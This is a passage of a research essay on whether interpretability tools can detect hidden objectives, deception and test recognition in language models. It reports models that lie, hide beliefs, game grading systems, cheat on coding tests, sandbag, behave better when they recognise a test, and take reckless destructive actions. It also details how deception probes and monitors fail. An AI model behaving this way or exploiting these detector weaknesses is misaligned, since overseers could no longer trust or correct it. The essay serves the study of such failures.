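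Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact. A lesion study of single neurons would have missed this, much as lesions miss redundant parts of a brain.

### Does a readable neuron make a readable network?

Reactions to the essay differed widely. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it "a major moment in scientific history". Others quoted in *Media Monitor* were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center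 thought that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are about different things, so they don't conflict. Jonas and Kording knew from the start that every transistor in the microprocessor has exactly one job, to act as a switch. A label for each part is useful, and a neuron's label is much more informative than "switch". But labels leave out how the parts work together, which a description of a mechanism has to include.

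The number of parts is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 models and counted how many neurons each must keep per token to prevent the error from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, undivided models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The count rose sixfold in the Qwen3 family and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite family.

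At ten words per neuron, the descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma model would run to almost three million words. Someone with a narrow question, such as why the model wrote "John", would need far fewer, because most of those neurons will be irrelevant to it. The inneratom-ai post credits earlier work by Transluce, another research group, which found that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. But summarizing everything a model is doing seems to be getting harder as models get larger.

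The post also gives reason to doubt that Goodfire's 7.8% is typical. The model has one expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If that expert is counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai had not tested the claim that 90% of poles have one job. Bushnaq's point about autoencoders is also relevant to all these figures, because a 2.9% rise in average error could hide the complete loss of an ability the model seldom uses.

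### Agents that experiment, and analysis of the weights

Whichever parts turn out to be right, a network has far too many for people to examine by hand. Neuroscientists have always had more cells than they could study, but AI agents remove that limit for networks. Agents can also design experiments for each neuron instead of applying one analysis to all of them, which addresses a weakness of the microprocessor study. When Cammarata's team looked closely at neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, they often found that the error came from the tool. The Titanic neuron, for example, had seemed to fire on unrelated text, but it was predicting the word "boat", which a tool that looked only at earlier words couldn't detect.

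One model may fail to detect another's mistakes. The labels in the *Neuron Persona Library* come from Claude Haiku 5.5, and no person has checked them. An agent asked to describe a neuron will usually produce a description, even if the neuron is in a random network, so using agents requires the same controls as any other method.

More labour also doesn't extend the range of inputs. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the field's original purposes was to anticipate problems before anyone encounters them, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions based on ordinary text may not cover such cases. Goodfire's writing test shows that ordinary text doesn't produce the full range of activations, since the agents' descriptions led to activations stronger than any in 10 billion tokens.

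The weights, by contrast, determine what a network does on every input, including those nobody has tried. Some researchers therefore divide up the weights instead of the activity. They write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern and outputs another. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and for any given input, most of them must be unused, so that removing those leaves the network's behaviour intact. These requirements constrain the answer more than an autoencoder does.

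One such method, Goodfire's VPD, found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt superposition there, meaning that many hidden concepts share the same neurons. Linsefors does expect superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The individual numbers in that list are poor candidates for parts. The introduction *feature manifolds* explains that one could rotate the whole list and every weight table that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. Kalman found a similar freedom in linear systems. Neurons lack this freedom because each passes through its own nonlinear function.

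This approach still depends partly on the choice of inputs. Researchers decide which pieces are active by running the network on data, so a piece that matters only for rare prompts can look as if it does nothing.

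## Can these methods find the mechanisms that alignment cares about?

A mechanism that a model uses only for rare prompts may still matter most. Alignment researchers worry mainly about hidden objectives (goals that a model pursues without revealing them), deception, and models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

The mechanisms that matter for alignment, such as hidden objectives, are harder to find than the edge detectors in V1. Hubel and Wiesel could turn a slit of light until a cell stopped responding, and the slit was easy to define. A hidden objective is a pattern in what a model would do across many situations, so no single answer can show that a model has one. A model that agrees with everything a user writes might be seeking the user's approval, or it might just have a habit of agreeing. The difference would appear only where disagreeing earned more approval.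 The mechanism may also be inactive in almost all the data a researcher collects.

Researchers don't have an agreed way to label examples of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Only the bluff is strategic deception, which is the most dangerous kind in an AI because a model capable of it could also mislead the people testing it.

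Behaviour often doesn't show whether a model is deceiving strategically. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications from data that favoured certain nationalities. Training penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. It may have planned to get round the penalty, or it may only have learned which words go with which applicants. A deception detector should perhaps respond to the first and not the second, so nobody can say whether it should flag these summaries.

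### From activity to a mental process

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they use a brain scan to work out what someone is thinking or feeling. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack criticised a common step called reverse inference. Experiments typically support statements like "when people use language, this area is active". Reverse inference turns this into "this area is active, so the person is using language", which follows only if nothing else activates the area. In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers concluded that rats found nursing pups more rewarding than cocaine because nursing produced more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward.

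Such an inference can still provide some evidence. Poldrack used 3,222 comparisons from a database of brain-imaging studies to calculate how much in the case of Broca's area, which is well known for its role in language.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. Activity there multiplies the odds that someone is using language by about 2.3, which would raise a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.69. By a common convention, a multiplier below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

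The multiplier depends on how selective the signal is. It rose to 4.5 when Poldrack used a cube of brain tissue 4 millimetres wide, and fell to 1.7 for a cube ten times as wide. A single feature in a language model might be far more selective than any brain region, and researchers can test it on as many inputs as they like, but they still have to know what it is selective for. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion and deception, points out that a feature may be active when a model discusses other people's deception. According to the review, it is unclear whether such a feature would help prevent the model's own deception.

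### When deception is rare

Even a very selective detector can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of deception by 95, which is very strong evidence. But if only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers would give these results:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers |
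|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,500 honest answers.

A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged answers. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would flag about 90 of the deceptive answers and 100 of the honest ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. But if both detectors respond to spy stories, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

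The first detector is useful even on its own. The 10,094 answers it flags include 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, whereas the same number of answers chosen at random would include about one. Whether this is good enough depends on how much effort it takes to check a flagged answer and on what happens to the model or its user in the meantime.

### Do deception probes work in new settings?

Most deception detectors that use internal activity are probes. In a widely used design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the researcher gives a model the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher trains a probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction preceded the sentence. The probe ignores the last few tokens of the sentence, so it can't rely on whether the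 sentence turns out to be true. The researcher then applies the probe to the model's answers in other situations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2%.

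Later tests also showed that a probe's success depends heavily on how closely its training resembles the test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. It measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Training with the original pair of instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, but only 0.374 on a set in which the model, under pressure, contradicts facts it knows. Probes trained on part of the same set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

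The activations therefore contained the information, but a probe trained in another setting often missed it. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variance among 2,000 probes. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the single wording that did best on separate validation data, the average rose only to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each set with hindsight raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. This is sensible for a known threat, but it can't help with a kind of deception that nobody has anticipated.

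Even a probe that works in a new setting may have learned the wrong thing. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe might have learned to recognise the template.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests to find out what earlier probes had learned. They asked three models the same questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone like a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is a loose definition of lying, but a user who reads the answer gets the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

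In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with scores between 0.86 and 0.94. However, only the false answers came after instructions to play a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When the true answers came after the same instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

Another test separated honesty from obedience. In one question, the model had to add 7 and 6 and write the answer in square brackets. The team then gave the probes two answers, "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and several scored below 0.1. Honest answers in the probes' training data had usually also been obedient, and the probes had relied largely on obedience. The exception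 scored 0.956 here but did very badly on other tests.

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that included cases where the model had to disobey in order to tell the truth. It scored about 0.98 on the role-play questions, even when the true and false answers followed the same instructions. This is a real improvement, and it shows that researchers can remove a confounding factor once they know about it. But other factors probably remain. In Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed the obedience test and two similar tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 on the role-play questions.

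### Told to lie or trained to lie

In most of these experiments the model lies because a prompt tells it to, whereas a model with a hidden objective would lie because of its training. Researchers can train a model to make false statements, but then they have to show that it is lying and hasn't merely learned a new response or a new belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained for such tests. They found limited evidence that the models believed anything other than what they said.

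They therefore trained 13 models to hide a belief and looked for signs of it in other tasks. One model was supposed to believe that its user was female but deny knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine "allée" when the user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but said it had no information about gender when the user asked directly.

The table compares three detectors on models instructed to lie and on the specially trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the fraction of lies a detector catches and the fraction of honest answers it lets through. Guessing gives 0.5.

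| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, scored 0.82. But this detector had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden beliefs, in order to verify them.

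The first probe may separate lies from honest answers better than its 0.52 suggests. Its AUC on the trained models was 0.75, so it still tended to give lies higher scores. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold using ordinary requests, and that threshold didn't suit the new models. Someone with labelled lies from a model could choose a better threshold, but someone doing a real audit wouldn't have those labels.

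### Audits of models with planted objectives

A detector for a particular behaviour is little use to an auditor who doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with a new model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide this. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The teams' methods included looking at which sparse-autoencoder features were active, but they had other methods too, so their success doesn't show how much the internal ones contributed.

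Sheshadri and colleagues compared the methods on a larger scale. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one behaviour each from a set of 14, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

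An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Talk to the model | 35.5% |
| Also see how it continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also see what it writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Also see how it continues many answers already begun for it | 51.6% |
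| Also push its internal activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some of the easier models. In models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was harmful partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

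One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by talking to the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it got ideas for questions from features for AI governance and criticism of government. But prompting the model with raw text and starting its answers for it each worked in 15 attempts. Another model cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder showed features for programming-contest problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating.

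The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, so the tools might do better with a more capable investigator. Questioning isn't always enough either. In another 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, it failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Raw text was most useful for models that had learned from documents. It produced the best result, success in 86.6% of attempts, when those models had received the weaker training against confession. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw is likely to write something similar when it continues a document, so the agent was partly recovering the training data. If an objective arose without such documents, the training data would contain no descriptions of it to recover.

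### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant faults because they need ground truth, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes is often missing for misalignment that arises naturally. But planted faults are less realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activity, whereas a fault that developed gradually might be more spread out.

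In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a quirk is planted in a model affects attempts to identify it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. They then used four methods to try to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity on unrelated prompts.

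The versions differed greatly in how easy they were to read, though they should have been about equally easy if the methods detected only the quirk. In the most realistic version, the researchers altered part of the data from a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. This version was often among the hardest to read. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Otherwise, no way of planting a quirk made models consistently easier or harder to read across quirks and methods.

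These models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the results can't show how difficult a real hidden objective would be to find. A natural objective might be easier to find if it affected much of what the model does. But the results do show that success rates on planted faults depend partly on how the faults were planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations of models' behaviour in the wild, says it is unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted behaviours extend to natural ones.

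One response is to make models with planted behaviours more realistic. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that a model has kept its general abilities and that its reasoning and activations still look natural, as well as that it has the planted behaviour. In their models with demographic biases in medical reasoning, the results of these checks were related to how well an AI investigator could find the bias. The checks can't establish that a planted bias works like one a model picked up by itself, because "natural" here means close to the model before the bias was planted.

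### Does the model recognise a test?

Test recognition is easier to study than a hidden objective because researchers know which prompts are tests. It is also widespread in real models, so researchers don't have to plant it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, reports AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, but only 2.3% of interactions included a disclosure that it thought it was being evaluated. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. Someone who relied on what the model wrote would have missed most of its test recognition, and a larger share than with the previous model.

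Developers have started to look inside models for signs that they can distinguish tests from real use. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish the two, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The ability alone would not be alarming, because tests usually differ from real conversations in style and subject, and a network can represent such differences without using them.

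Intervention can show whether recognising a test affects behaviour. When assessing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested, then inhibited the internal representations of that awareness. The model behaved slightly worse. The same intervention later increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. This suggests that some good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them, which neither the answers nor a probe could have shown. But as with lesions, the intervention may have disrupted something else. The result is convincing only if equally strong interventions in unrelated directions have less effect.

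Models can also recognise during training that they are being graded. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that analysed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks that were easy to cheat on showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness seemed to affect how the model presented its work, such as whether it added caveats, but not the code.

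Anthropic also used internal analysis to study a known fault in Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic writes that its analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If this conclusion rests only on which representations were active, it is a reverse inference, and its strength depends on what else activates them. They might also be active when the model considers a rule and decides that it doesn't apply. Researchers could test the claim by changing the activity and seeing whether the model stops, or carries on but describes the action differently.

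### The dispute over interpretability for safety

In 2025, three influential statements disagreed about what this work should aim for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers need something like a brain scan for AI, and that it should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He argued that behavioural tests can't rule out deception because a deceptive model would behave well while someone was watching. He cited the four-team experiment as early evidence that such diagnosis is possible.

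Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the following month with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect an explanation of it short enough for a person to follow. They noted that interpretability methods had for years attracted excitement and then disappointed. They preferred a top-down approach, which finds patterns of activity across the whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty and uses them to monitor or control the model.

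Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a third approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and urged researchers to start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task where they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if that is just asking the model or reading its reasoning.

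The evidence since then doesn't fully support any of them. *AuditBench* counts against Amodei's hope in the short term, because internal tools added less than better questioning. But it tested particular tools with a weak investigator, and a brain scan would be most valuable for a model that questioning can't expose. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a complete explanation may be too long to be useful. But researchers understood the fly's compass without a complete explanation of its brain, and an auditor's question may also be narrow. Their alternative is close to the deception probes, which have often tracked obedience or the style of a prompt instead of deception.

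The pragmatic approach fits the evidence best, since simple methods have often done as well as complicated ones. Its weakness is that it relies on measurable tasks, and progress on planted quirks might not carry over to real objectives. Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, argue that nobody yet has the examples of strategic deception needed to test a deception detector properly.

### Raising an alarm, explaining a fault and certifying a model

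Part of the disagreement comes from treating interpretability's different jobs as one. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Interpretability could help at each stage, first to certify that a model has no serious fault, then to raise an alarm, and finally to explain a fault that has already appeared. Most of the available evidence is response-based, meaning it shows which internal activity goes with which inputs or behaviour. Such evidence is much more useful for some of these jobs than for others.

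A probe can work as an alarm without identifying the mechanism behind deception. If it responds to something correlated with deception, it can direct human attention to the right 1% of answers. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors and consider it plausible. It mainly requires that the correlation hold when the probe is used, and the failures on role-play and trained lying show how easily it can break. It could also break if a model changes in ways that make its misbehaviour harder to see.

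A researcher needs more than a correlation to explain a known fault, but also has much more to work with. The researcher knows the behaviour, has prompts that cause it, and can rerun the model on them with any part changed. Neuroscience has succeeded in similar conditions, with a narrow question, controlled inputs and rival hypotheses that predict different results. Recordings can suggest hypotheses, which interventions can then test. The result explains the fault on the prompts the researcher tried, but may not cover other causes of the same behaviour.

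Certification is by far the hardest, because it relies on the absence of a signal. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of models without one finds nothing. The chance falls to 0.6% if the detector catches 95% of hidden objectives, but only to 8% if it catches 20%. The detector's result is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell which figure applies without knowing how often the detector catches real hidden objectives.

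So far, researchers can measure that only on objectives they planted themselves. Cooney and colleagues describe a further circularity. To test a lie detector, researchers must first show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the "strong hope" of making confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not it is honest.
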